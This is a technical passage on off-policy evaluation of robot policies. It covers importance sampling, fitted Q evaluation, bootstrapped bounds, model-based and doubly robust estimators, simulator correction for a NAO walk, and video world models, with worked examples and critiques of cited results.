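The drawback of weighted importance sampling is that it biases the estimate towards the old gait's performance. With one logged attempt, the weight cancels and the estimate is that attempt's return. Much the same happens on long tasks even with thousands of attempts, because one attempt tends to hold most of the total weight. If that attempt succeeded, the estimated success rate is close to 1. The bias shrinks as data accumulate, but the concentration inequalities apply to averages of independent, unbiased values, and this ratio is not such an average. Thomas and colleagues therefore use it only to score candidate policies. Bootstrapping the estimate gives a semi-safe bound.

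Per-decision importance sampling drops ratios that cannot matter. The centimetres that the robot gains at decision 50 do not depend on commands it issues later, so their weight needs only the first 50 ratios. Each attempt then contributes

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × rₜ × (product of the first t ratios)

where rₜ is the reward at decision t and γ is the discount factor. In the one-motor example, the weight on decision 50 has a second moment of 7.4, compared with 5 × 10⁸ for the full ten seconds. Later rewards benefit less, and the last one doesn't benefit at all. An all-or-nothing return for falls arrives only at the end of the attempt, so per-decision weighting leaves it unchanged. The engineer could instead record a cost of 1 at the moment of a fall, which would give early falls smaller weights. But reweighting failures tends to make the new gait look too safe.

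Estimating the action probabilities from the log, instead of using the recorded ones, can also help. Consider a policy that chooses action A with probability 0.9, for a return of 1, and action B with probability 0.1, for a return of 10. Its expected return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The engineer runs this policy 100 times, and by chance B comes up 14 times instead of 10, so her plain average is 2.26. If she estimates the behaviour policy from the same log, its probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, and she weights the returns by 0.9/0.86 and 0.1/0.14. The estimate is then exactly 1.9, as it would be for any log that contains both actions. The weights remove the error caused by chance in which actions the policy drew, but not the error caused by chance in how the floor and the robot respond.

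On a robot, an engineer never sees the same joint angles twice, so she must fit a model of the behaviour policy instead of counting how often each action occurred in each state. Fitting a model is also the only option when a person steered the arm with a joystick and nobody knows the true action probabilities. The fit has to be extremely good, because small errors in the probability ratios still compound over 500 decisions. People also react to things the log does not record, and then no function of the logged state describes their behaviour correctly.

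### Collecting data with a different policy

Niekum's first "bad assumption" was that the best data for evaluating a policy come from running that policy. The two actions above show why it is wrong. When the engineer runs the policy itself, most attempts return 1 and a few return 10, so her average depends heavily on how many tens she happens to get. Suppose she chooses B more often and corrects with importance weights:

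| Probability of choosing B | Variance of one weighted return | Attempts for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the policy itself) | 7.29 | 729 |
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 240 |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 88 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.526 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 13.64 | 1,364 |

When A has probability 0.474 and B has probability 0.526, the weighted return is (0.9/0.474) × 1 = 1.9 for A and (0.1/0.526) × 10 = 1.9 for B. Every attempt gives the right answer, so one is enough. The last row shows that changing the probabilities too much is worse than not changing them at all.

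The general rule is to make each trajectory more or less likely in proportion to its return. If H is a trajectory and g(H) its return, the ideal behaviour policy produces H with probability

Pr(H | π_e) × g(H) / ρ(π_e)

Niekum lists the formula's limitations in his slides. The formula contains ρ(π_e), the quantity the engineer wants to know, and it requires a known reward function, positive returns, and deterministic transitions.

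Hanna, Thomas, Stone and Niekum therefore proposed, in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017), to approach the ideal gradually. They start from the evaluation policy and adjust the behaviour policy's parameters θ by gradient descent on the mean squared error of the importance-sampling estimate. Nobody can compute that error, because it depends on the unknown ρ(π_e). But the estimate is unbiased for every θ, so the error equals the expected square of the weighted return minus ρ(π_e)², and the unknown term does not change with θ. Its gradient is

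∂MSE/∂θ = E[ −IS(H, θ)² × Σ ∂/∂θ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where IS(H, θ) is the weighted return of a trajectory H collected with π_θ. The physics drops out here too, as it does from the importance weight. Each update makes the actions in a trajectory more likely in proportion to the square of its weighted return. In the two-action example, the weighted returns start at 1 and 10, so a trajectory with B pushes a hundred times as hard as one with A, and the updates move towards B until both weighted returns reach 1.9.

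The resulting drop in variance is the efficiency gain that Niekum judged not good enough. The method also can't improve estimates from an existing log, because it works by collecting new data. In addition, the strict bounds require independent attempts, but here each behaviour policy depends on the attempts before it. A cautious engineer would stop the search, freeze the behaviour policy, and compute the bound only from attempts made after that.

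A worse problem on hardware is that the ideal behaviour policy can cause the very accidents whose risk is being measured. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate expected damage instead of distance. A stumble does 1 unit of damage and happens in 10 percent of attempts, while a broken leg does 1,000 units and happens in 0.1 percent. Stumbles contribute 0.1 to the expected damage and broken legs contribute 1, so the ideal behaviour policy breaks the leg in ten out of eleven attempts. She would want this in a simulator, where rare failures otherwise take many attempts to observe and breaking a leg does no harm.

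### Weighting states, or learning their value

All the weights so far compare whole sequences of actions. But if two attempts arrive at the same posture by different routes, they have the same prospects from there, provided the state description is complete. It should be enough to compare how often each gait visits that posture and issues a given command in it. Estimators built on this idea multiply each logged reward by

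(share of time the new policy spends on this state and action) / (share of time the log spends on it)

The weight is not a product over decisions, so if earlier commands had no lasting effect on posture, its second moment at decision 500 in the one-motor example would be 1.04 instead of 5 × 10⁸.

Nobody knows these shares for the new policy, so the engineer has to estimate the ratio from logged transitions. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this involves a minimax optimisation, which fits one function to satisfy a set of conditions and another to find violations of them, and that researchers had not validated this step on camera images. A learned ratio is much steadier than trajectory weights, which vary wildly but are correct on average, but its bias is unknown.

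Fitted Q evaluation avoids ratios altogether. It learns a function Q(s, a), the expected return if the robot issues command a in state s and follows the new policy from then on. The learning uses one logged transition at a time:

1. Take a logged state, command, reward r and next state s′.
2. Query the new policy for the command a′ that it would issue in s′.
3. Set the target for Q(s, a) to r + γQ(s′, a′), using the current version of Q. At the last decision of an attempt, the target is r alone.
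4. Fit Q to the targets by regression, recompute them, and repeat until Q settles.

The estimate of the new policy's return is the average of Q over the logged starting states, evaluated at the new policy's first command in each.

Long tasks are far less of a problem for fitted Q evaluation because it can join pieces of different attempts. In Thomas's grid world, importance sampling failed because the mediocre policy had to choose "down" nearly a hundred times in a row. Fitted Q evaluation only needs that policy to choose "down" on that square now and then, and it did so about a third of the time. The method also suits robots in that it needs no record of the behaviour policy's probabilities and accepts a deterministic new policy, since step 2 requires only a command.

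With fitted Q evaluation, the engineer gives up control over whether the estimate is too high or too low. Where the log lacks the new policy's commands, importance sampling underestimates the policy's value, while fitted Q evaluation uses whatever value the regression produces for an unfamiliar command. That value can be too high, and step 3 then passes it back to every earlier state.

### Fitted values on robot arms

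*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* by Irpan and colleagues (2019) was an early attempt to evaluate robots from camera images. According to Deng and colleagues, Irpan's team found that importance sampling and learned dynamics models both struggled on image-based grasping, and proposed ranking policies by a classification score instead. The score measures how well a Q function separates promising actions from hopeless ones, so it does not estimate the success rate.

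Deng and colleagues tried to estimate the return itself. Their Q function takes as input the command, a written instruction, and camera images processed by DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network. A second pretrained model supplies the missing reward by classifying the final image of each attempt as a success or a failure.

They tested it on four groups of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Each task had 50 human demonstrations and 25 attempts by half-trained policies, for a total of 750 logged attempts per group. They compared its estimates with the true discounted return, measured over 200 simulated attempts, and with the estimates of three video world models, which are learned simulators that generate the images a policy would see.

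| Task group (maximum decisions) | Error of fitted Q | Error of best world model | Error of fitted Q, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (220) | 3.4% | 8.4% | 19.2% |
| Object (280) | 4.6% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Goal (300) | 2.3% | 8.0% | 23.1% |
| Long (520) | 5.6% | 54.4% | 30.9% |

An error of 5.6 percent on tasks of up to 520 decisions is far lower than importance sampling can achieve at that length. Much of that accuracy comes from pretraining. With a vision network trained from scratch, the error on the longest tasks was 32 percent.

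Deng and colleagues discounted the returns in this table by 0.99 per decision, so they differ from success rates. On the longest tasks, a policy that succeeded in 43 percent of its attempts had a return of only 0.029. A low return can therefore mean that a policy often fails or that it is merely slow. Their other simulated test had no discounting, which makes it easier to interpret. The policy had to complete five subtasks in a row and did so 76 percent of the time. The estimate of 54 percent was still well off, but much closer than the world models' 0 percent.

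The real-robot test used a small tabletop arm that stacked coloured blocks, with about 500 decisions per attempt. The log held 150 human demonstrations and 100 attempts by a policy not being evaluated. The three evaluated policies had true success rates of 33, 58.5 and 81 percent, measured over 100 attempts per task. The automatic success labels were right 83 percent of the time. The estimates were off by an average of 7.5 percent, compared with 10.3 percent for the best world model. Deng and colleagues give a margin of 5 points on the 7.5 percent figure, but call it a 95 percent confidence interval in one place and a standard deviation in another. With only three repetitions, the two differ by a factor of about 2.5.

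A relative error of 7.5 percent on a success rate of 81 percent is about six percentage points. If the relative error were the same for all three policies, running them would match that accuracy with about 30 attempts for the best and 230 for the worst, and would also give a confidence interval. The advantage of the learned value is that the same 250 logged attempts can be used to evaluate many more policies. That is a good reason to use it during development, when an engineer may have dozens of versions to compare, but a weak one for the final decision on whether a robot falls in fewer than 1 percent of its attempts.

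Two further experiments show how the estimates fail. The last column of the table gives the errors when the log contained only human demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. The Q function was biased upwards because it had hardly any failures to learn from. Most robot logs are like this, because people record demonstrations to teach a task and discard the bad ones.

Deng and colleagues also evaluated a policy that moved at random and never succeeded, so its true return was zero on every task. The estimates were roughly 0.18 to 0.25 in the Spatial group and 0.36 to 0.55 in the Object and Goal groups, as high as those of the trained policies or higher. An engineer who relied on these estimates could have approved a robot that moves at random. Importance sampling would have given a uselessly low bound for the same policy, which is a much safer error. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend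 the method only for policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour, such as successive versions from one training run.

Time limits cause another error. If an operator stops every attempt after 250 decisions, the log shows a failure even when the robot was about to succeed. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, replaced the sum of rewards with a measure of whether the robot will ever reach its goal, a property that control theorists call liveness. They set l(s) to −1 in goal states and 1 everywhere else, and define the value by

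V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min{l(s), V(s′)}

A state k decisions before success then has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.993, this value is about 0 a hundred decisions before the goal and −1 at the goal. Wang and colleagues fit this function twice, first on successful attempts only and then on all attempts. In the second fit, the values from the first replace l(s), so a state in a timed-out attempt gets a favorable value if it resembles a state from a successful attempt.

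They tried it on two simulated tasks and on a real arm that a person steered to fold a cloth. On the cloth task, the value function correctly predicted success within the time it actually took at 64 percent of the moments they checked, compared with 30 percent without the second fit and 20 percent for a standard method that averages observed outcomes. The new method did worse on the timed-out attempts, where it recognised 92 percent of moments as unpromising, compared with 99 percent for the standard method. The simulated tasks showed the same trade-off.

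That trade-off may be worthwhile for steering a policy or spotting a bad grasp early, but not for a safety test, because it makes the evaluator more optimistic about attempts that failed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the over-optimism and say they cannot yet characterise the bias systematically. The method also evaluates only the policy that produced the log, so the engineer could not use it to assess a new gait. She also could not recover a success rate by averaging the values, because half the training attempts were successes by design.

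### When an interval around a learned value is valid

A biased estimate can still be useful if the engineer knows how large the bias might be. She could bootstrap fitted Q evaluation by resampling the logged transitions, refitting Q from scratch on each resample, and using the spread of the resulting estimates to form a confidence interval. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) worked out when this method is valid.

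The theorem assumes bounded rewards and independently sampled transitions. It also has a demanding coverage condition, which is that every state-action pair the new policy might visit has a probability above some fixed ε > 0 in the data. Under these conditions, the interval contains the true value with the stated probability, minus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The coverage condition rules out joint angles and motor torques that vary continuously. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/ε pairs of state and action can each have a probability above ε. The new policy may therefore visit only a finite number of pairs. Kostrikov and Nachum also proved that a milder and more common assumption is not enough. That assumption limits the ratio between how often the new policy visits a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. The bootstrap works only for quantities that change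 smoothly when the data change slightly, and under the milder assumption the estimate can still jump. It relies on an arbitrary default for a pair that never occurs in the data, then switches to the observed outcome as soon as the pair occurs once.

Even with full coverage, the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of unlimited data. If the log contains a single transition, every resample is identical and the interval shrinks to a point. On Frozen Lake, a small simulated grid with slippery squares, Kostrikov and Nachum built intervals from 200 separate logs of each size. The intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, and the shortfall was severe below 50 attempts, a number that many robots would need a productive day to reach.

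They proposed two fixes. The first, regularisation, pulls the estimates for rarely seen pairs towards the default. This removes the jump, but the interval then surrounds the value that the regularised estimate converges to, not the true return. The second adds copies of the data with slightly higher and lower rewards so that the resamples vary more. When the added noise was a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation, the Frozen Lake intervals were close to correct and slightly conservative. The amount of noise that is sufficient in theory is much larger. For γ = 0.99 it is about 122 times the largest possible reward, which would make the interval too wide to be useful.

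On three simulated robots with continuous movements, the repaired method gave far better intervals than bootstrapped importance sampling, and fitted Q evaluation did better than a learned dynamics model. Without regularisation, some intervals were so wrong that they lay outside the range of the plots. But these experiments used only five random seeds per setting, too few to confirm that the intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Even if all five had contained it, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that such intervals succeed more than about 55 percent of the time. Robot logs also depart from the theorem because the 500 transitions in one attempt are far from independent. An engineer who counts transitions instead of attempts will greatly overestimate how much evidence she has.

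### Ranking policies without bounding them

Much of the recent work on evaluating robots offline has the easier goal of ranking policies correctly. *Critical Interval MSE*, by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), shows how well this can work. The usual quick check compares a policy's commands with an expert's over a whole demonstration. Most of a demonstration consists of moving the arm through open space, where large differences are harmless, while a small error during the grasp ruins the attempt. Huang and colleagues had a vision-language model mark the critical parts of each demonstration, such as grasping and inserting, and measured the error only there, after allowing for small differences in timing.

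Across 27 policies in simulation, this error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success rate, where −1 would be perfect agreement, compared with −0.61 for the plain error. Among policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the plain error tended to be higher for better policies (+0.90), while the new measure had a correlation of −0.70 and correctly identified the best policy. On skills absent from the training data, the new measure's correlation weakened to −0.69.

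A ranking of policies can be perfect even if every policy is unsafe, and the ranking measure doesn't include the estimated success rates that could reveal this. Halving or doubling every estimate of return leaves the ranking unchanged. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, fitted Q evaluation was off by 22 percent on the longest tasks for a policy that also read its own joint positions, yet its correlation with the true returns across three versions of that policy was still 0.83. Conversely, a lower bound of zero for every policy is valid but gives no way to rank them.

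Estimators without guarantees can still be combined with a high-confidence test. In the procedure of Thomas and colleagues, the guarantee depends only on the final test, so any method can choose the candidate. An engineer can rank fifty gaits with fitted Q evaluation or a critical-interval error, however biased, and test only the winner. A bad ranking would waste time on a failed test, but it would not raise the probability of approving a bad gait above δ. The test still needs fresh data and a bound that holds even if the learned values are wrong.

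## Learned models and simulators that are wrong

An engineer who can make only a few attempts on the robot can use her log to learn a model of how it responds to commands, and then try the new gait on that model. Simulated attempts take very little effort, but the model's errors affect their results. A biased model doesn't have to lead to biased estimates, and Niekum listed the belief that it must among his bad assumptions. The engineer can combine a wrong model with importance weights so that the model's bias disappears as data accumulate. On many robots, however, those weights are useless or unavailable.

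### Simulated attempts in place of weights

A dynamics model takes a state and a command and predicts the next state, usually as a probability distribution. The engineer fits the model to the logged transitions. To simulate an attempt, she picks a starting state, then repeatedly computes the new gait's command and draws the next state from the model until the attempt ends. She estimates the gait's expected return by averaging the returns of many simulated attempts.

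This involves no ratios of action probabilities, so she doesn't need to know how the old gait chose its commands, and the new gait can be deterministic. The estimate also tends to vary much less from log to log than an importance sampling estimate. But it can be wrong on average, for two reasons.

Suppose the robot moves forward 2, 4 or 6 centimetres when the gait commands a stride of that length, but its foot slips on an 8-centimetre stride and it gains only 3. If the old gait never tried 8, a straight line fitted to the log predicts a gain of 8. The log has no data on that stride, so the prediction depends entirely on the assumption of a straight line. Now suppose the log covers all four strides equally. The best-fitting line predicts a gain of 4.5 centimetres for the longest stride and 4 for the 6-centimetre stride, so the engineer would still choose the one that slips. Repeating the same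 strides a thousand times would not help, because the true relationship rises and then falls, which a straight line cannot do.

Small errors also build up on long tasks, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted posture. After a few hundred decisions, the simulated robot may be in postures the real one would never reach.

### A limit on the bias

In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum derived an upper limit on this bias that depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the divergence is the average, over real attempts, of the logarithm of the ratio of an attempt's true probability to its probability in the model. It is zero for a perfect model.

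Write ρ̂(π) for the model's estimate of a policy's expected return, L for the horizon and r_max for the largest reward at one decision. If the log comes from the same policy that the engineer is evaluating, then

|ρ̂(π) − ρ(π)| ≤ 2√2 × L × r_max × √KL

Suppose a task has 100 decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, so that every return lies between 0 and 100. A divergence of 0.125 per attempt gives a limit of 2.83 × 100 × 0.354 = 100. At this divergence or any larger one, the engineer learns nothing from the limit because it is at least as large as the whole range of returns.

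A model with a divergence of 0.125 can be very accurate. Spread over 100 decisions, that is 0.00125 per decision. If the next state is a single normally distributed number, a prediction error of one-twentieth of a standard deviation produces this divergence. Over 500 decisions, an error of about one forty-fifth of a standard deviation produces the same total.

Some of this looseness is avoidable. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. Hanna, Stone and Niekum put this limit at √(2KL), but the standard inequality gives √(KL/2), which is half as large. The limit on the bias can be halved again because returns are never negative. With both improvements, the limit in the example falls from 100 to 25. Even so, limiting the bias to 0.01 for an all-or-nothing return over 500 decisions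 would require predictions accurate to about a thousandth of a standard deviation.

When the log comes from the old gait, the engineer has to estimate the new gait's divergence from attempts that the new gait did not make. The importance weight w(τ) therefore returns:

KL = average over the old gait's attempts of w(τ) × log[true probability of τ / model's probability of τ], with both probabilities calculated for the new gait

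The weights make the divergence hard to estimate, though they do not change its size. The limit for a finite log includes a term that depends on the largest possible weight. With a largest weight of 10⁹, as in the simplified Mountain Car, and 100,000 attempts, that term alone would make the limit more than 5,000 times the largest return.

Computing the divergence also requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows. For discrete states, the engineer can replace the divergence with the cross-entropy, a common training loss that is never smaller. But cross-entropy also includes randomness that no model could predict. If every command has two equally likely outcomes, even a perfect model has a cross-entropy of 0.69 per decision, and the limit for 100 decisions is about 2,350, far above the scale's maximum of 100. For continuous states, such as joint angles, the cross-entropy can be smaller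 than the divergence, so the result may not be a valid limit.

Hanna, Stone and Niekum acknowledge that the limit is too loose to subtract from an estimate, and instead use it to identify when a model can be trusted. The bias should be low if the model predicts transitions well, with more weight on those the new gait is likely to produce. An engineer can check this on attempts she did not use to fit the model.

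### Two ways to bootstrap with a model

Their first method, model-based bootstrapping, resamples the logged attempts, fits a new model to each resample and simulates the new gait in each model. It then takes the lower bound from the sorted average returns, as before.

The spread of these averages reflects the uncertainty from having few attempts, but not the error from using the wrong class of models, because all the models share that error. In the stride example with all four strides in the log, the predictions for the longest stride would cluster more tightly around 4.5 centimetres as data accumulated, and the engineer would end up with a narrow interval that excludes the true value of 3 centimetres.

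Their second method keeps the importance weights and uses the model only to make them less noisy. Recall the example of two actions, where A returns 1, B returns 10, and the policy under evaluation chooses B one time in ten, for an expected return of 1.9. Suppose the log comes from a policy that chose B 95 percent of the time. A logged A then has a weight of 18 and a logged B a weight of about 0.105. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction of the expected return and adds a correction for each logged action:

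model's expected return + weight × (observed return − model's prediction for that action)

| Model's predictions for A and B | Model's own estimate | Corrected value for a logged A, and for a logged B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, weights only | none | 18, 1.05 | 1.9 | 13.6 |
| 1.2 and 9 | 1.98 | −1.62, 2.09 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 and 9 | 3.6 | −32.4, 3.71 | 1.9 | 61.9 |

Both models are wrong, yet the corrected values average exactly 1.9 with either one. The better model reduces the variance about twentyfold, so one attempt with it is as informative as roughly 20 without a model. The worse model more than quadruples the variance, so a bad model can be worse than using none, even though it doesn't shift the average.

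For tasks with many decisions, Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed the weighted doubly robust estimator. It starts from an estimate that combines per-decision and weighted importance sampling, and subtracts

Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × [wₜ q̂(sₜ, aₜ) − wₜ₋₁ v̂(sₜ)]

Here i runs over attempts, and wₜ is an attempt's share of the total weight after t decisions. The model supplies q̂, the predicted return after a particular command, and v̂, the predicted return from a state, averaged over the new gait's possible commands. With ordinary weights, the two terms in the bracket cancel on average, because multiplying by one more ratio converts the old gait's probabilities into the new gait's. Statisticians call such a term a control variate, which reduces the variance of an estimate without shifting its mean. The cancellation requires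 v̂ to be exactly the average of q̂ over the new gait's commands, which may not hold if an engineer trains a separate network for each.

According to *Bootstrapping with Models*, this method inherits the bias of weighted importance sampling towards the old gait's performance, although Niekum labelled it "Unbiased!" in his slides. That bias shrinks as the log grows, whereas the bias from a wrong class of models does not.

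### Mountain Car and CliffWorld

*Bootstrapping with Models* tested both methods on two simulated tasks, with 2,000 resamples for each lower bound. A million simulated attempts at each task provided the true expected return. For each log size, Hanna, Stone and Niekum repeated the procedure 400 times on Mountain Car and 100 times on the other task, and counted how often a lower bound was above the true value.

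On Mountain Car, the old policy accelerated at random and the new one reached the goal in about 35 decisions. Each action was held for four updates, which shortened the horizon to 100 decisions. The model was a table of observed transitions, and the car stayed where it was whenever the log lacked a combination of state and action. This is pessimistic on Mountain Car, because the car loses one point for every decision before it reaches the goal. The same rule would be dangerously optimistic for a walking robot whose return depends only on whether it falls, because a robot that stays in its current posture never falls.

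Both model-based methods reached a tight bound with less data than importance sampling alone, except on the smallest logs, where the pessimistic assumption loosened the bound from model-based bootstrapping. Their bounds were about equally tight, with error rates well below the permitted 5 percent. With only two logged attempts, any of the methods could exceed 5 percent.

The other task, CliffWorld, has continuous states and commands. A point moves across a plane towards a goal and receives a large penalty if it goes over a cliff. Its next position and velocity depend linearly on the current ones, plus random noise, so linear regression is a correct class of models. The researchers compared it with a wrong class, which used the squares and cubes of the position and velocity but left out the values themselves.

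With the correct class, the doubly robust bound was tight from the start and improved further. With the wrong class, model-based bootstrapping quickly converged to a bound that was too low. The doubly robust method with the wrong class did worse than weighted importance sampling, which uses no model, on smaller logs and better on larger ones. The researchers suspected that errors in the predicted values had increased the variance, as the worse model does in the two-action example.

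The error rates on CliffWorld were close to the permitted 5 percent, but this is limited evidence that the method is sound. If a method's true error rate is 5 percent, 100 repetitions will usually give between one and nine errors, so the experiment can't distinguish a sound method from one that errs somewhat too often. The wrong model also happened to underestimate the policy's value, and a bound that is far too low almost never exceeds the true value, however bad the model. A model that overestimated the value could have led the method to approve a bad policy nearly every time.

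### Choosing a method for a robot

Hanna, Stone and Niekum recommend model-based bootstrapping if the model predicts unseen data well. If the model's quality is unknown or the task is hard to model, they prefer the doubly robust method. When the model is clearly poor, bootstrapped importance sampling is safer. When the guarantee must be strict and there is enough data, they recommend a concentration inequality.

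They also warn that the engineer must rescale returns to between 0 and 1 before bootstrapping importance-weighted returns. Most weights are close to zero, so they pull the estimate towards zero. Returns on Mountain Car are negative, so zero is better than any policy can achieve, and without rescaling the lower bound would be too high.

The doubly robust method pulls its estimate of the new gait's performance towards the old gait's. This is harmless when the engineer only wants to know whether the new gait is better, because the pull can raise a worse gait's estimate towards the old gait's level but not past it. But if she requires a fixed level, such as a 99 percent chance of staying upright, a good old gait can help a worse new one pass.

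The researchers recommend model-based bootstrapping when the new policy is deterministic or the behaviour policy is unknown, because importance weights then fail or are unavailable. They note that both conditions are common on robots, as is a shortage of data, but that complex, nonlinear robot dynamics are hard to model. A robot may therefore need the method that depends most on the model where the model is least reliable. The recommended check on the model is also unavailable, because it needs the same importance ratios to weight the model's prediction errors. A deterministic behaviour policy is a problem for every method, because the data it collects has too little variety.

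### Correcting a simulator for a walking robot

An engineer can start with a physics simulator and correct it instead of learning a whole model from a small log. Correcting a simulator almost certainly produced the improvement from 19.5 to 28 centimetres per second in Niekum's challenge. Niekum did not name the method in his slides, but the figures match those of Hanna and Stone (2017). In *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, they raised the speed of a NAO, a small humanoid robot, from 19.52 to 27.97 centimetres per second.

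Their initial policy was a hand-coded walk that teams had used in robot football championships. It is deterministic, so its log could not have supported importance sampling. They ran the following procedure:

1. Run the walk 15 times on the robot and record the joint angles and commands.
2. Train a network f to predict how the real joints will respond to a command.
3. Run the walk in the simulator, and train a second network to find the command that moves the simulated joints to given angles.
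4. Whenever the policy issues a command in the simulator, use f to predict the real joints' response, use the second network to find the simulator command that reproduces it, and execute that command instead.
5. Search for a faster walk in the corrected simulator and test the best candidates on the robot.

In SimSpark, one of the two simulators used, joints reach the commanded angle almost instantly, while the real joints lag behind. If a real knee would cover only 5 of a commanded 15 degrees before the next command, the correction sends the simulator a command of about 5 degrees instead. The engineer does not have to adjust friction coefficients or motor constants.

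Hanna and Stone mixed the corrected command with the original one to stop network errors from making the simulated robot twitch, using as much correction as they could without making the walk unstable. They also limited simulated attempts to 7.5 seconds in SimSpark and 10 seconds in Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, because errors build up over time. A real attempt with the initial walk lasted about 20.5 seconds.

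The search adjusted 15 parameters of the walk, such as the height of each step. In each of ten rounds it tried 150 settings and simulated each one 20 times, for a total of 30,000 simulated attempts. Hanna and Stone then ran the best setting from each round five times on the robot. Including the 15 initial recordings, the robot made 65 attempts, or roughly twenty minutes of walking.

The best walk reached 26.27 centimetres per second. After Hanna and Stone recorded that walk, corrected the simulator again and repeated the search, the speed rose to 27.97. One cycle with Gazebo reached 26.89. The total gain of 43 percent makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was, because the initial walk ran at 75 percent of its maximum speed setting, the fastest they had found reliably stable. At the full setting, the initial walk averaged 24.3 over five attempts without a fall, so the fastest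 learned walk was about 15 percent faster.

To check that the correction was responsible, Hanna and Stone learned walks in SimSpark and tested them in Gazebo, which stood in for the real robot. They ran each method ten times:

| Simulator used for learning | Average gain in speed | Runs without a stable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 11.1% | 7 of 10 |
| With random noise in the commands | 18.9% | 5 of 10 |
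| Corrected | 22.5% | 1 of 10 |

This is good evidence that correcting the simulator works better than just making the walk tolerate noise. But the corrected simulator is accurate only near the walk that produced the recordings, so a second cycle needs new ones. On average, the best walk came from between the second and third rounds, after which the search increasingly exploited the simulator's remaining errors.

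The method also assumes that some simulator command can reproduce any movement of the real joints. Hanna and Stone expected this to fail when the robot pushes against something that resists it. Because f predicts only one response to each command, a foot that occasionally slips on the real floor may never slip in the simulator. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) replaced this prediction with a range of possible responses. For the real-robot experiments, the researchers laid foam packing under the turf of a robot football field, so the forces on the feet changed with every step.

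### A faster walk without a guarantee

Hanna and Stone reached the speed in Niekum's challenge, but gave no guarantee about how often the robot would fall while it learned. They tried each candidate walk five times on the robot and rejected it if the robot fell even once. They reported that the robot fell in almost every attempt with an unstable walk. The robot therefore had to fall before they could identify a walk as unstable.

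The five attempts also give only weak evidence about the winning walk. If a single walk completes five attempts without falling, the 95 percent lower bound on its probability of staying upright is 0.55. Correcting for the ten candidates that could have passed lowers the bound to about 0.35. Hanna and Stone had a reasonable argument for so few trials, since in their experience walks were either steady or fell nearly every time. But a walk that falls once in twenty attempts would still complete five without a fall 77 percent of the time.

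The search discouraged falls but did not limit their probability. The score for each simulated attempt was the average speed in centimetres per second, with 15 subtracted if the robot fell. If a fall has no other effect on the average speed, a walk at 28 centimetres per second that falls in one attempt out of ten scores 26.5 on average, which beats a walk at 26 that never falls.

Hanna's (2019) dissertation, *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Off-policy and Simulated Data*, covers both the corrected simulator and the bootstrapped lower bounds. An engineer could also bootstrap the correction by refitting f to resampled recordings. This would show how much the predicted speed depends on those 15 attempts, but every corrected simulator would still have the same wrong floor.

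### Video world models

For tasks such as picking up a banana, the state includes objects that joint sensors do not measure. Many researchers now use a video world model, a large network that takes a camera image and the robot's commands and generates the images that should follow. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), researchers usually estimate a policy's success rate by letting it respond to the generated images. A person or a vision-language model can then judge whether each generated attempt succeeded.

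Researchers often assess these models by how well predicted success rates correlate with real ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses this correlation as its central measure. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model preserved the ranking of policies and imitated arm movements well but had difficulty producing realistic contact with objects.

Some studies report a high correlation between predicted and real success rates, but the figures are quite uncertain. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot's own undirected play, reported 0.877, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per policy. With six policies, a rough 95 percent interval around 0.983 runs from 0.85 to nearly 1. A success rate of 50 percent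 measured over 20 real attempts has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

A model's predictions can have large errors even when they correlate perfectly with real success rates, just as they can when they rank policies perfectly. If three policies succeed in 20, 50 and 80 percent of real attempts and the model predicts 50, 65 and 80 percent, the correlation is 1, but the estimate for the worst policy is 30 points too high. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports errors of this kind, with both the new model and the older one it improved on making tasks look easier than they were on the real robot.

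*DreamTrue* (2026) measures the size of the error by comparing people's judgements of generated videos with outcomes in a conventional simulator, not on a physical robot. The test used 240 command sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. The baseline model's success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and the new model's by 7.1.

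The baseline's errors were worst for poor policies, because it often generated a successful ending after a failed grasp. A line fitted to its predictions gives a success rate of 8.7 percent for a policy that never succeeds. The new model removed most of this overestimation, predicting success rates only 0.4 percentage points too high on average. But that average is small partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel across the 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The error for a single policy is likely to be closer to 7 points, which is far too large for certifying a failure rate below 1 percent.

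The test was also easier than evaluating a new policy, because the model received commands that the policies had already issued, and the policies did not have to react to its generated images. Such commands can contain clues about the outcome, for example when an arm reaches for the same object twice.

World models can also be too pessimistic. Those that Deng and colleagues tested predicted no successes for a policy that usually succeeded.

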